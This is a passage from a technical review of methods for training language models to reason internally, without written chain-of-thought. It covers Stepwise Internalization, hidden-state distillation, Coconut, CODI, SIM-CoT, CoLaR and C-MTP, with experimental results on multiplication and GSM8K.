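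The same control failed on coin flips, where training on direct answers gave only 54.5%. The slow procedure clearly helped there, and the student recovered about 93% of the gap. But the student still wrote about 50 tokens per problem, far more than a yes or no requires, so it may have done some of the work in visible text. The judging task gives clearer evidence, because the distilled judge wrote only four tokens, compared with more than 2,000 for Branch-Solve-Merge, and agreed with people more often. It also changed its verdict less often when the two replies swapped places (12% of the time, compared with 57% for direct answers). But the filter had removed the examples where the teacher changed its verdict, so the training data already favoured consistency.

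On GSM8K, the share of the gap recovered was about −1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't work for complex mathematical reasoning, but the training data were also poor. Only 7,461 answers survived the majority vote, and only 56.8% of those were correct. Deng and colleagues had already found GSM8K's training set too small for implicit CoT.

Still, the pattern fits the theory fairly well. A judge can weigh several criteria at once, and the final state of a coin depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. In school mathematics, each calculation more often depends on the result of the one before it.

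### Learning the answers of a tree of subquestions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed Iterated Amplification, a method for training models on tasks too complicated for a person to do or judge directly. An expert splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the results. The model is then trained to give the combined answer in one go, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who can consult the model.

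One of their five test tasks resembles the numbered boxes described earlier. Each of 64 items points to another, and the question asks where *k* links lead, for *k* up to 63. To follow 13 links from item *x*, the expert asks the model where six links lead from *x* and gets *a*. It then asks where six links lead from *a*, gets *b*, and looks up the single link from *b*. At first the model answers at random, so the expert is reliable only on questions it can answer by lookup alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the expert can use it to follow slightly longer chains, which the model then learns in turn. Each training example involves just one level of splitting, so nobody has to work through the whole tree of subquestions.

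The other tasks included finding the distance between two points in a network and finding the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. A simple program served as the expert, and a second model learned to imitate it, which kept the number of calls to the program between 6,000 and 24,000 per task. Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on correct answers, which required tens of millions of examples. Models trained with amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly, but needed about twice as much computation per question. The experiments do not show whether people can split real problems as neatly as the program splits these.

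Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model's method to differ from the expert's. They write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the model may learn to treat a problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because solving the pieces separately is often inefficient. Discarding the decomposition also means the final model gives no subanswers for a person to check.

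### What answers alone can pass on

In the experiments of Yu and colleagues and of Christiano and colleagues, the student trains only on questions and final answers. If one teacher reasoned for 2,000 tokens and another copied the same answers from a key, the student's training would be identical, so its hidden computation can't depend on how the teacher reached the answers. Snell and colleagues gave their student slightly more information by also training it to match the teacher's probabilities for each answer token, but it wasn't trained on the reasoning steps either. These students are better thought of as no-CoT models with an unusual source of answers than as implicit-CoT models.

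The amplification experiments support this view. A network trained on correct answers, without splitting questions into subquestions, learned the same tasks. The slow splitting procedure was valuable because it produced training answers without anyone having to supply them, and the network had to find its own way of reaching those answers.

Training on rationales exposes a student model to the reasoning steps, so it could in principle internalize them. But better answers don't prove that it has when shuffled rationales produce most of the same improvement. A more convincing experiment would use problems that need several dependent steps, compare against a no-CoT model trained on the same questions, and show that scrambling the steps removes most of the gain. Researchers would still have to look for the intermediate results in the hidden states. Other methods tie the student more closely to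 the steps, either by training it to copy a teacher's hidden states or by starting with written steps and gradually removing them.

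## Removing the written steps during training

In 2023, Deng and colleagues trained a student model to reproduce a teacher model's hidden states. A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber got better results by deleting the written steps a few tokens at a time while training continued. Most later work builds on this simpler method.

### Copying a teacher's hidden states

If the teacher has *L* layers and writes *T* step tokens, it produces a grid of *L* × *T* hidden states along the way. For GPT-2 Small and a four-digit multiplication, that is 12 × 47, or 564 vectors. Deng and colleagues keep only 12 of them, one per layer, along a diagonal. At layer *l*, they take the state at step token number

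⌊1 + *g*(*l* − 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For multiplication, they set the gap *g* to (*T* − 1)/(*L* − 1), which here is 46/11, or about 4.2. Layer 1 then supplies its state at the first token, layer 2 at the fifth and layer 12 at the last.

Training has three stages:

1. The student reads the question and then receives the teacher's 12 vectors in place of its own hidden states. It learns to give the answer from these. At this point the teacher still has to write its steps.
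2. A second network, the emulator, learns to predict the 12 vectors from the question alone, one per layer. Training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and the actual vectors.
3. The student receives the emulator's predictions instead of the teacher's vectors, and the combined system trains on final answers. This stage needs no worked solutions.

The diagonal suits the emulator because the emulator's early layers, which have done little computation, only have to predict states from early in the solution. On four-digit multiplication, the diagonal gave a validation accuracy of 100%. Taking all the vectors from a single layer gave 84.4% or 57.6%, depending on the layer. Taking them all from the first step token gave 29.9%, about the same as direct answering. That token is always a marker between the question and the steps, so the teacher hasn't written any steps when it produces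 those states.

### When two correct solutions average to neither

Suppose Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, and the question is how many she has in total. One worked solution starts with 30 + 25 and another with 25 + 30. The teacher's hidden states differ between the two, but the emulator's only input is the question, so it can't predict which solution the teacher will write.

To simplify, suppose the state is a single number, +1 for the first solution and −1 for the second, and that both are equally common. If the emulator predicts +1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. If it predicts 0, its squared error is always 1. Training therefore pushes it towards 0, which corresponds to neither solution.

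Deng and colleagues address this with a mixture model, in which the emulator predicts several candidate states at each layer and a probability for each one. The emulator used only a few of the candidates when they had no fixed meaning, so the researchers tied each one to a token. For example, the candidate labelled "30" learns the state for solutions that start with 30, and the one labelled "25" learns the state for solutions that start with 25. In use, the system relies almost entirely on the most probable candidate. The mixture raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy on GSM8K from 11.2% to 20.2%. It wasn't necessary for multiplication, because each problem had only one set of steps.

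The labels also made the emulator's states readable. After the second stage, the states decoded to text much like the teacher's equations. After the third, they decoded to unrelated words, and GPT-2 Medium's accuracy had risen from about 10% to 21.9%. When Deng and colleagues froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached 13.0%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on letting the states diverge from the teacher's.

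In the final tests, this method recovered about 25% of the gap on GSM8K for GPT-2 Small and 18% for GPT-2 Medium. In multiplication, GPT-2 Small solved 97% of four-digit problems but only 10% of five-digit ones, while GPT-2 Medium solved 96% of the five-digit problems. Results from the next method showed that GPT-2 Small's 12 layers are enough for the longer calculation, though Deng and colleagues had suggested they might be too few.

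### Deleting the steps from the left

Deng, Choi and Shieber call their method Stepwise Internalization. It needs no emulator and no separate student. A model first learns to write all the steps *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ and then the answer *y*. Training then continues on the same problems with the first *s* step tokens missing, so the loss becomes

−log P(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*)

and *s* grows on a fixed schedule:

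*s*(*t*) = ⌊Δ · *t* / *E*⌋

Here *t* counts training updates, *E* is the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens removed per epoch. Once *s* reaches *m*, only the answer is left. Deng, Choi and Shieber set Δ to 8 for multiplication. A nine-digit problem has 246 step tokens, so removing them all takes about 31 epochs.

The paper's example is 12 × 34, with every number written units digit first because carrying starts from the units. The question becomes 2 1 × 4 3, and the partial products 48 and 360 become 8 4 and 0 6 3.

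| Stage | Steps the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model has to produce the 4 of 48 without having written the 8. From stage 2 onwards, both digits of 48 are missing from the text, and the model has to account for them when it writes the answer. By stage 6, the text contains neither partial product.

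Even then, the model writes the answer one digit at a time and can read the earlier digits. Writing the product of two nine-digit numbers takes about 18 forward passes, so the result doesn't show that a single pass can do the whole multiplication. A no-CoT model gets the same number of passes, so the comparison is fair.

Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, which can destabilize training. One reason is that the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, scales each change using a running record of recent ones, and a deletion makes that record misleading. Deng, Choi and Shieber therefore reset the optimizer each time they remove another token. They also use removal smoothing, which deletes a random number *o* of extra tokens, with probability proportional to *e*^(−*λo*). With their setting of *λ* = 4, this deletes no extra tokens 98% of the time, and the other 2%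 gives the model some early training on later stages.

### What happens without the safeguards

Deng, Choi and Shieber tested these choices on seven-digit multiplication, where the written steps take 148 tokens. With the full method, accuracy fell to zero at one point but then recovered. Without removal smoothing, it fell to zero after about 50 tokens were deleted and never fully recovered. Without optimizer resets, the same happened after about 100 tokens were deleted. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8.

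Deleting steps from the end worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning. The researchers suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions between the remaining steps and the answer to do the work of the deleted ones. When the first steps are deleted, they think the model can spread that work over the whole question.

Each of these comparisons rests on one training curve, and results can depend heavily on the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their seed, yet one solved the task and the other failed. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration with 30 seeds on simpler tasks and saw the same pattern, with runs either doing well or doing no better than guessing. A single failed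 run is therefore weak evidence that a setting can't work.

### Near-perfect multiplication, mixed results on word problems

These are the results for GPT-2 Small on multiplication:

| Digits in each number | No-CoT | Hidden-state distillation | Stepwise Internalization | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | not tested | 95% | 100% |
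| 9 | 0% | not tested | 99% | 100% |

On nine-digit problems, the internalized model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote its steps. Twelve layers can't carry out 246 written steps one after another, so the model must do much of the work in parallel. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory described earlier doesn't rule this out.

The word problems of GSM8K gave a less consistent picture:

| Model | No-CoT | Stepwise Internalization | Explicit CoT | Share of the gap recovered |
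|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Mistral 7B scored higher than GPT-4 did at the time when answering directly, which was 44%. Phi-3 gained only three points, which could easily be chance on a test of 1,319 questions, so its true gain may well be zero.

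Mistral is larger than Phi-3 and did much better, so size alone can't explain the difference. Both models also had the same deletion schedule, which removed eight tokens per epoch and left no written steps after about five epochs, so the schedule alone can't explain it either. Phi-3 may have adapted less well to that pace. *SIM-CoT* (2025) cites earlier reports that this kind of gradual training makes larger models lose abilities they already had. Phi-3 also relied more on written steps from the start, since it beat Mistral with them but did worse without them. Another possibility is that Phi-3's training run went badly, which repeated runs could check.

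### Stopping partway

A developer can also stop training before all the steps are removed. On 11-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small got no problems right after every step was removed. With some steps left, it got more than 70% right at four times the speed of explicit CoT. Deng, Choi and Shieber suggest using such partially internalized models when full internalization fails.

Because the method removes the written steps from the beginning, a model halfway through this process writes only the end of its solution. A reader sees the last partial results but not the steps that led to them.

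Tsilivis and colleagues trained a single model on solutions of every length at once, from no written steps to all of them, and gave it a hint about how long its response should be. The trained model could answer directly or write out every step, depending on the hint. This often worked without a schedule for gradually removing steps.

### Whether the model needs the written steps

The comparison with a no-CoT model controls for the network, the test questions and the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. It doesn't separate the effect of the steps' content from the effect of gradually increasing the difficulty by deleting them. Deng, Choi and Shieber mention a team that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without any steps, by training it on a mix of shorter and longer problems.

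Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained a model on gradually harder problems without showing it any written reasoning. Each problem gives a set of rules about invented categories and asks for the next step of a proof. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right next step from a dead end, and raised the maximum by 8 each time the model reached 98% accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, got 98% on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. It got about 45% when it trained on the full range from the start with the same amount of computing.

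As with deleting tokens, the pace mattered. Raising the lookahead by 64 at a time made training stall at 128. Progress also slowed as training went on. The fitted curves, when extrapolated, level off at a lookahead of 51 for a model with 410 million parameters, 82 for one with 1.4 billion and 235 for one with 2.8 billion.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied why direct training fails. Using Stepwise Internalization, they trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Direct training reached less than 1%, even with a 12-layer network. The directly trained network learned the lowest three digits of the product and the highest one, but never the four in between, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. The replication is useful but not independent, because the team included Deng and Shieber.

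The network also learned those middle digits without written steps, and multiplied perfectly, when Bai and colleagues added a second training target. This target required a simple readout of the hidden states to match the running total behind each digit of the answer. The running total is itself an intermediate result, though, so the network was still taught step by step.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the format. Writing numbers as a single line of digits separates digits that are used together in long multiplication. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each operation involves only neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. If this is right, the 0% for direct training partly reflects the format, and the jump to 99% is weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

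A more direct test would be to scramble the steps, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with rationales, and then gradually delete them. If scrambled steps worked nearly as well as intact ones, the model couldn't be internalizing the steps' content. Deng, Choi and Shieber didn't run this test.

### Hidden shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues studied counters, which add each new number to a running total and keep only the remainder after division by some *n*. If *n* is 7 and the total is 5, adding 4 gives a new total of 2. The model reads up to 25 numbers and has to give the final total. The written steps are the running totals. Training without the written steps failed on these tasks, but gradually deleting the steps during training often worked, sometimes even in a network with one layer.

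A one-layer network can't update the total 25 times in sequence, so it must have learned a shortcut. With the same number of parameters, wide networks also internalized the steps more often than deep ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea of "vertical" reasoning, in which each layer takes over some of the written steps.

The shortcuts were less reliable when Tsilivis and colleagues tested the models on sequences whose numbers added up to unusually biased totals. Models that wrote their steps did almost as well as before, but internalized models were far less likely to pass. In the two plotted runs, accuracy on these sequences fell progressively as more steps were removed. A model can therefore seem to have fully internalized the steps when tested on problems that resemble its training data, yet have learned something narrower than the written procedure.

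Counters were harder to internalize when *n* was prime. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can handle *n* = 10 by tracking remainders for 2 and 5 side by side, while a prime can't be split this way. This can't be the full explanation, because 16 was also easier than 11 or 13, and it doesn't split into smaller independent parts either.

Two proofs show that training can find suitable parameters, not only that such parameters exist. Both concern parity, a task in which the model must determine whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. Standard gradient-based training can't learn this efficiently without intermediate results. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the parities of pairs as the first steps, then those of groups of four, and so on. With 16 secret positions among 30, there are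 15 steps in four levels. They delete a whole level at a time, which takes four stages instead of 15. In their experiment, each of the network's four layers learned to compute one level, and the network reached 100% accuracy.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer network, where the written steps are the parities of the first secret position, the first two, the first three, and so on. The trained network adds up the values at all the secret positions at once and checks whether the sum is odd, without computing any of the intermediate parities. So two networks can internalize written solutions to the same problem but differ in whether they still follow the steps.

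Both proofs rely on heavily simplified networks. Huang, Zhu and colleagues decide in advance which layer handles which level, and Tsilivis and colleagues build in the odd-or-even check. Huang, Zhu and colleagues also leave blank positions where the deleted steps were, which gives the network extra positions for computation. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (2025) similarly replaces deleted steps with placeholder tokens in an artificial translation task.

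Even when training succeeds, a small network can run out of capacity. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) applies gradual deletion to finding paths through graphs. A model with 1.6 million parameters planned perfectly on the simpler graphs, with solutions of up to six steps, but its accuracy collapsed on graphs that were deeper or had more branches.

### Longer and less regular solutions

Multiplication is unusually well suited to this method. Solutions to nine-digit problems all have the same layout, so deleting the tenth token removes the same part of the calculation each time. In word problems, the tenth token may be part of a multiplication in one solution and a subtraction in another. The GSM8K solutions were written as bare equations, and when Shen and colleagues tried the method on full sentences, it did worse than direct answering.

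Training time is another obstacle. At eight tokens per epoch, removing the competition solutions of about 350 tokens that Yerram and colleagues tested would take about 44 epochs, and removing a 10,000-token solution would take 1,250. Removing half of the remaining steps at each stage would take only about nine stages for 350 tokens. Halving works in the parity problem because the steps within a level don't depend on one another. Ordinary written reasoning doesn't mark which steps are independent, so someone would have to work that out before deleting them in such large chunks.

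## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words

A model that has internalized its reasoning steps gets no extra forward passes to replace the ones it would have used to write them out. A model can get some extra passes by feeding vectors, called continuous thoughts, back to itself in place of words.

Reasoning in continuous vectors takes almost no change to the network, but training a model to do it is difficult. A written solution supplies a correct next token at every position, but nobody knows what the correct vector would be, so researchers need another source of feedback. The methods differ mainly in which source they use.

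### Feeding a hidden state back in

When a model writes text, it computes token probabilities as softmax(*Wh*), where *h* is the last hidden state and *W* is a matrix of learned parameters. It then converts the chosen token *v* into a vector, its embedding *e*(*v*), which enters the first layer on the next pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that skips these conversions and feeds *h* itself into the first layer. This works because hidden states and embeddings have the same length.

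Let *F* stand for a forward pass that returns the last layer's hidden state at the final position. For a question *x*, the model computes *K* continuous thoughts one after another:

*h*ₖ = *F*(*x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ₋₁), for *k* = 1, …, *K*

It then goes back to picking tokens and writes the answer *y* with probability

P(*y* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*_K)

Suppose Walt walked 4 miles on Monday and six times as many on Tuesday, and his total for Monday to Wednesday was 41 miles. How far did he walk on Wednesday? With two continuous thoughts, an ideal run would go like this:

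1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the hidden phase. The last hidden state, *h*₁, represents 24, the product of 4 and 6.
2. *h*₁ enters the first layer as the next input. The model combines it with the 4 from the question, and the new hidden state, *h*₂, represents 28.
3. *h*₂ enters the first layer, followed by a marker that closes the hidden phase. The model subtracts 28 from 41 and writes 13.

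The steps are less tidy when Shen and colleagues run this problem through a trained CODI model with six continuous thoughts. When decoded into tokens, the first three hidden states are 24, an exclamation mark and 28. After that, punctuation alternates with 28 until the model writes 13. Shen and colleagues suspect that the punctuation states are intermediate stages of a calculation that takes more than one pass.

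Training traces how a small change in each parameter would affect the error in the answer. Picking a token interrupts this trace because the choice jumps from one word to another. A continuous thought skips that choice and changes smoothly, so training can use the error in the answer to correct the computation in every earlier pass. The loop also has no randomness, so the same question always produces the same thoughts.

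The model also needs a way to end the hidden phase. Hao and colleagues tried training a small classifier to do this and tried always using the same number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they used a fixed number.

### Coconut's curriculum

Coconut adapts the gradual deletion of Deng, Choi and Shieber, but removes whole steps instead of single tokens and puts vectors in their place. On school mathematics, two vectors replace each step. For Walt's problem, the stages would be:

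| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer, 13 |
|---|---|
| 0 | <<4\*6=24>> <<4+24=28>> <<41-28=13>> |
| 1 | 2 vectors, then <<4+24=28>> <<41-28=13>> |
| 2 | 4 vectors, then <<41-28=13>> |
| 3 | 6 vectors |

A final stage keeps the six vectors and deletes whatever text remains in solutions with more than three steps. If *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ are now whole steps, the loss after *k* of them have gone is

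−log P(*y*, *z*ₖ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*₂ₖ)

The vectors don't appear on the left, so training never compares them with anything. In stage 1, the two vectors only have to help the model write 4+24=28 and what follows. Hao and colleagues point out that the vectors therefore needn't be a compressed version of the deleted step, and that the model might find a more useful representation than the text.

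Training with continuous thoughts is slow. A model learning from written steps can process a whole solution in one forward pass because every token is known in advance. Continuous thoughts don't exist until the model computes them, so *n* thoughts take *n* passes, plus one for the remaining text. Caching earlier results avoids repeated computation, but the passes must still run one after another.

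### How much of the gain came from the vectors

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on GSM8K and on two logic tests about invented categories. ProntoQA gives facts such as "Each yumpus is a lorpus" and asks whether a statement like "Stella is not floral" is true. ProsQA, which they created, has more chains of facts that don't lead to the answer. One problem asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. He is a lempus, because he is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus. The average ProsQA problem has 23 names and categories, with 36 links between them.

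They also trained several variants to find out which parts of the method matter. Some use pause tokens, meaningless tokens that give the model extra positions to compute in.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| No-CoT | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| No-CoT with pause tokens | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Stepwise Internalization | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
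| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Coconut's curriculum with no vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut's curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

On GSM8K, Coconut recovered 67% of the gap, compared with 19% for the same curriculum without the vectors and 29% with pause tokens in their place, so the vectors clearly helped. But some of that lead may come from a schedule that suits Coconut better than the variants, since Stepwise Internalization recovered 51% with no extra passes. Hao and colleagues think Stepwise Internalization's finer-grained schedule may make training easier.

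On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points, but so did every other model that had its steps gradually removed, including those without vectors. The improvement must therefore come mostly from the curriculum. This weakens Zou and colleagues' explanation for Coconut's advantage. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits models on the logic tests.

Coconut also needed the curriculum. Without it, Coconut did slightly worse than direct answering on GSM8K and hardly better than guessing on ProntoQA. Feedback from the answer alone wasn't enough to teach GPT-2 to use its six extra passes.

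Accuracy on GSM8K rose as Hao and colleagues went from zero to one to two vectors per step, but with three it fell slightly and varied more between runs. The training error jumped when they added several new vectors at once. Larger models gained less from Coconut than GPT-2 did. Llama 3.2-3B went from 26.0% with direct answering to 31.7% with Coconut, and Llama 3-8B from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that these models' extensive training on text makes the switch to vectors harder. They also trained the Llama models with only one vector per step and one epoch per stage, compared with two vectors and three epochs for GPT-2, so lighter training may explain part of the difference.

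### CODI: matching one hidden state

Shen and colleagues blame the curriculum for Coconut's remaining shortfall. A model that forgets something in an early stage carries the damage into every later one. CODI has no stages. A single network learns two tasks side by side: as the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer, and as the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The training loss has three parts:

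*L* = *α* · *L*_teacher + *β* · *L*_student + *γ* · *L*_match

*L*_teacher measures how badly the network predicts the written steps and answer, and *L*_student how badly it predicts the answer after its continuous thoughts. *L*_match connects the two tasks. Both end with the prompt "The answer is:", and the hidden states at the colon are the last ones before the network starts to write the answer. If *t*ₗ and *u*ₗ are the teacher's and the student's states at the colon in layer *l*, and there are *M* layers, then

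*L*_match = (1/*M*) · Σₗ |*t*ₗ − *u*ₗ|

The matching term adjusts only the student's states, so training can't reduce it by making the teacher's states more like those of a poorly informed student. The term also allows the six thoughts to contain anything, in any order, as long as they bring the network to the state it would have reached after reading the written solution.

Shen and colleagues justify this choice with an approximate derivation in which the written steps add a shift to the hidden state at the colon, and the student learns to reproduce that shift. A hidden state collects information from earlier positions as a weighted sum, so the steps contribute their own terms. But the derivation leaves out the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1. In a real network, adding steps also takes weight away from the question, so the effect isn't a simple addition.

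The last written step causes a problem because it already contains the answer, as <<41-28=13>> does in the Walt example. The teacher can copy the 13 at the colon, and its hidden states there may contain little else worth learning. Shen and colleagues therefore delete the last step from the teacher's solutions. GPT-2 got 43.7% on GSM8K with this deletion and 31.7% without it.

Other variants show what the rest of the design contributes:

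| Variant of CODI, using GPT-2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7% |
| No matching of hidden states | 24.5% |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand | 27.1% |
| The same, but the student also learns to write steps | 42.2% |
| Separate teacher trained alongside such a student | 42.7% |
| No small network to adapt each thought before feeding it back | 42.5% |

Training works when the student both learns to write the steps and matches a teacher's states, but neither helps much alone. Without the matching term, accuracy was only 24.5%. Whether the teacher and student are the same network seems to matter little, because a difference of one point could easily be chance.

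CODI still computes its thoughts in sequence during training, so a correction based on the answer must pass back through six passes to reach the first thought. Shen and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem for longer chains. Training took about 36 hours on one A100 graphics processor for GPT-2 and about 48 hours for a Llama model with a billion parameters. Coconut and CODI have since become common test cases for latent reasoning. For example, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses both and extends them to Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.

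### SIM-CoT: making each vector stand for a step

Harder problems might benefit from more than six vectors, but adding vectors can also make training collapse. *SIM-CoT* reports training Coconut on GPT-2 with increasing numbers of vectors, two for each reasoning step. Accuracy generally improved up to four steps, or eight vectors. With five steps, or ten vectors, training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%.

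In a failed run, the vectors had become nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful run of the same length. The failed run's vectors had also moved away from ordinary token embeddings. When read as tokens, they were mostly numbers and no longer included the plus and minus signs that a calculation needs.

In successful runs, the average distance between vectors rose from 20.3 with vectors for one step to 28.3 with vectors for five, so the vectors didn't gradually become more alike as their number grew. A longer chain seems to raise the risk of a sudden collapse. *SIM-CoT* attributes such collapses to weak guidance. Coconut's final stage gives feedback only on the answer, and CODI adds feedback on the state just before it. Neither assigns a particular step to a particular vector, so nothing directly prevents two vectors from serving the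 same function.

SIM-CoT adds a second language model, the decoder, during training. The decoder receives one continuous thought *h*ₖ, without the question or the other thoughts, and has to write the matching step *z*ₖ. This adds the loss

*L*_step = −Σₖ log P_decoder(*z*ₖ | *h*ₖ)

to the usual loss on the answer. The decoder's errors also adjust the main model, which has to put enough information into *h*₁ to recover 4\*6=24 and enough into *h*₂ to recover 4+24=28. Developers discard the decoder after training, so the finished model answers as quickly as before.

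This discourages identical vectors because the decoder has to assign the same probabilities whenever it is given the same vector. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are identical, the best it can do is give each of the two steps a probability of one half, for a total loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.4. With *K* identical vectors and *K* different steps, the loss is at least *K* log *K*, which is about 16.6 for eight steps. With distinct vectors, the loss can approach zero.

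In *SIM-CoT*'s own tests, the decoder raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8% with GPT-2, and training remained stable with up to 16 vectors. It added only 0.6 points to CODI on the same model, perhaps because CODI already gives more guidance than Coconut. With a billion-parameter Llama model, it added 3.4 points to CODI, though Yerram and colleagues found a gain of less than one point when they ran both methods. Larger decoders, with three or eight billion parameters, lowered the same Llama model's accuracy to about 50%, below the 52.7% it reached with CODI alone. These decoders may represent information in ways that don't fit the smaller model.

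### Building the vectors from the text

Yerram and colleagues describe Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT as *indirect supervision*, because the written steps influence the vectors only through a later prediction. In *direct supervision*, developers calculate every target vector from the text before the model runs, so the model can train on a whole solution in one forward pass, as it does with words.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, introduced Compressed Latent Reasoning, or CoLaR. It divides the written solution into groups of *c* tokens and merges the embeddings in each group:

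*v* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_c) ÷ √*c*

Dividing by √*c* keeps the merged vectors at the same scale as the original embeddings. If the entries of the embeddings are uncorrelated and have variance *σ*², the sum of *c* embeddings has variance *cσ*², and dividing by √*c* brings it back to *σ*². Averaging divides by *c* instead, which would shrink the variance to *σ*²/*c*. Tan and colleagues found that averaging groups of five reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 26.8% to 20.6%.

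CoLaR adds an output layer that predicts a mean and a spread for each entry of the next vector. In use, the model draws a vector at random from this distribution and feeds it back as input. The ordinary output layer learns to predict one randomly chosen token from the next group and also determines when to stop. Training varies the compression factor *c* between 1 and 5, so a user can later choose how much to compress. For a problem about the price of spoons, one model used seven vectors with *c* = 2 and three with *c* = 5. With *c* = 2, the tokens closest to its vectors spelled out the full calculation.

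Because CoLaR draws its vectors at random, it can try several hidden routes to the same answer. Xu and Sato's result about random trials doesn't cover noisy latent methods like this one. Tan and colleagues used the randomness for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts and training strengthens the successful ones, especially the short ones. On competition mathematics, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8.9% to 14.3% and cut its average chain from 57 vectors to 10. Before reinforcement learning, a version without randomness did just as well on GSM8K.

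C-MTP, the method of Yerram and colleagues, avoids predicting vectors at all. It also merges groups of *c* tokens, with a plain average, but trains the model to predict the tokens in the next group:

*L* = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(*t* | *x*, *v*₁, …, *v*ᵢ₋₁)

where *t* runs over the tokens in group *i*. A small added network turns one hidden state into *c* sets of token probabilities. In use, the model picks a token from each set, averages their embeddings and feeds the average back in. Yerram and colleagues saw no difference between dividing by *c* and by √*c*. The scale may matter less here because C-MTP uses one group size throughout and never has to predict the vector itself.

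C-MTP still picks words, several at a time, and a developer could record them. However, the average loses their order, so the tokens 21, / and 7 produce the same vector for 21/7 and 7/21. The model also picks all the tokens in a group at once, so it can't choose one based on the others. In one error, it wrote 3\*2=6.67, adding a ".67" token that would have fitted a different calculation.

### What each method trades away

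| Method | Training cost | Number of vectors | What each vector has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | One pass per vector, plus one for the text; several stages | Fixed | Nothing directly; it must help predict the remaining text |
| CODI | One pass per vector, plus passes for the teacher and the answer; no stages | Fixed | Nothing directly; the state before the answer must match the teacher's |
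| SIM-CoT | As for Coconut or CODI, plus a decoder | Fixed | One written step, which the decoder must recover |
| CoLaR | One pass for the whole solution | Varies with the solution | The scaled sum of the next *c* token embeddings |
| C-MTP | One pass for the whole solution | Varies with the solution | The next *c* tokens, whose average becomes the vector |

CODI takes longer to train than C-MTP, but the gap is smaller than the number of passes suggests. Yerram and colleagues timed one training update of a billion-parameter Llama model on a batch of 16 examples. The update took 822 milliseconds for CODI with six thoughts and 343 for C-MTP. With 32 examples, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.6. Each continuous thought adds only one position to text that the network has already processed and cached, so it takes much less time than a full pass over the question.

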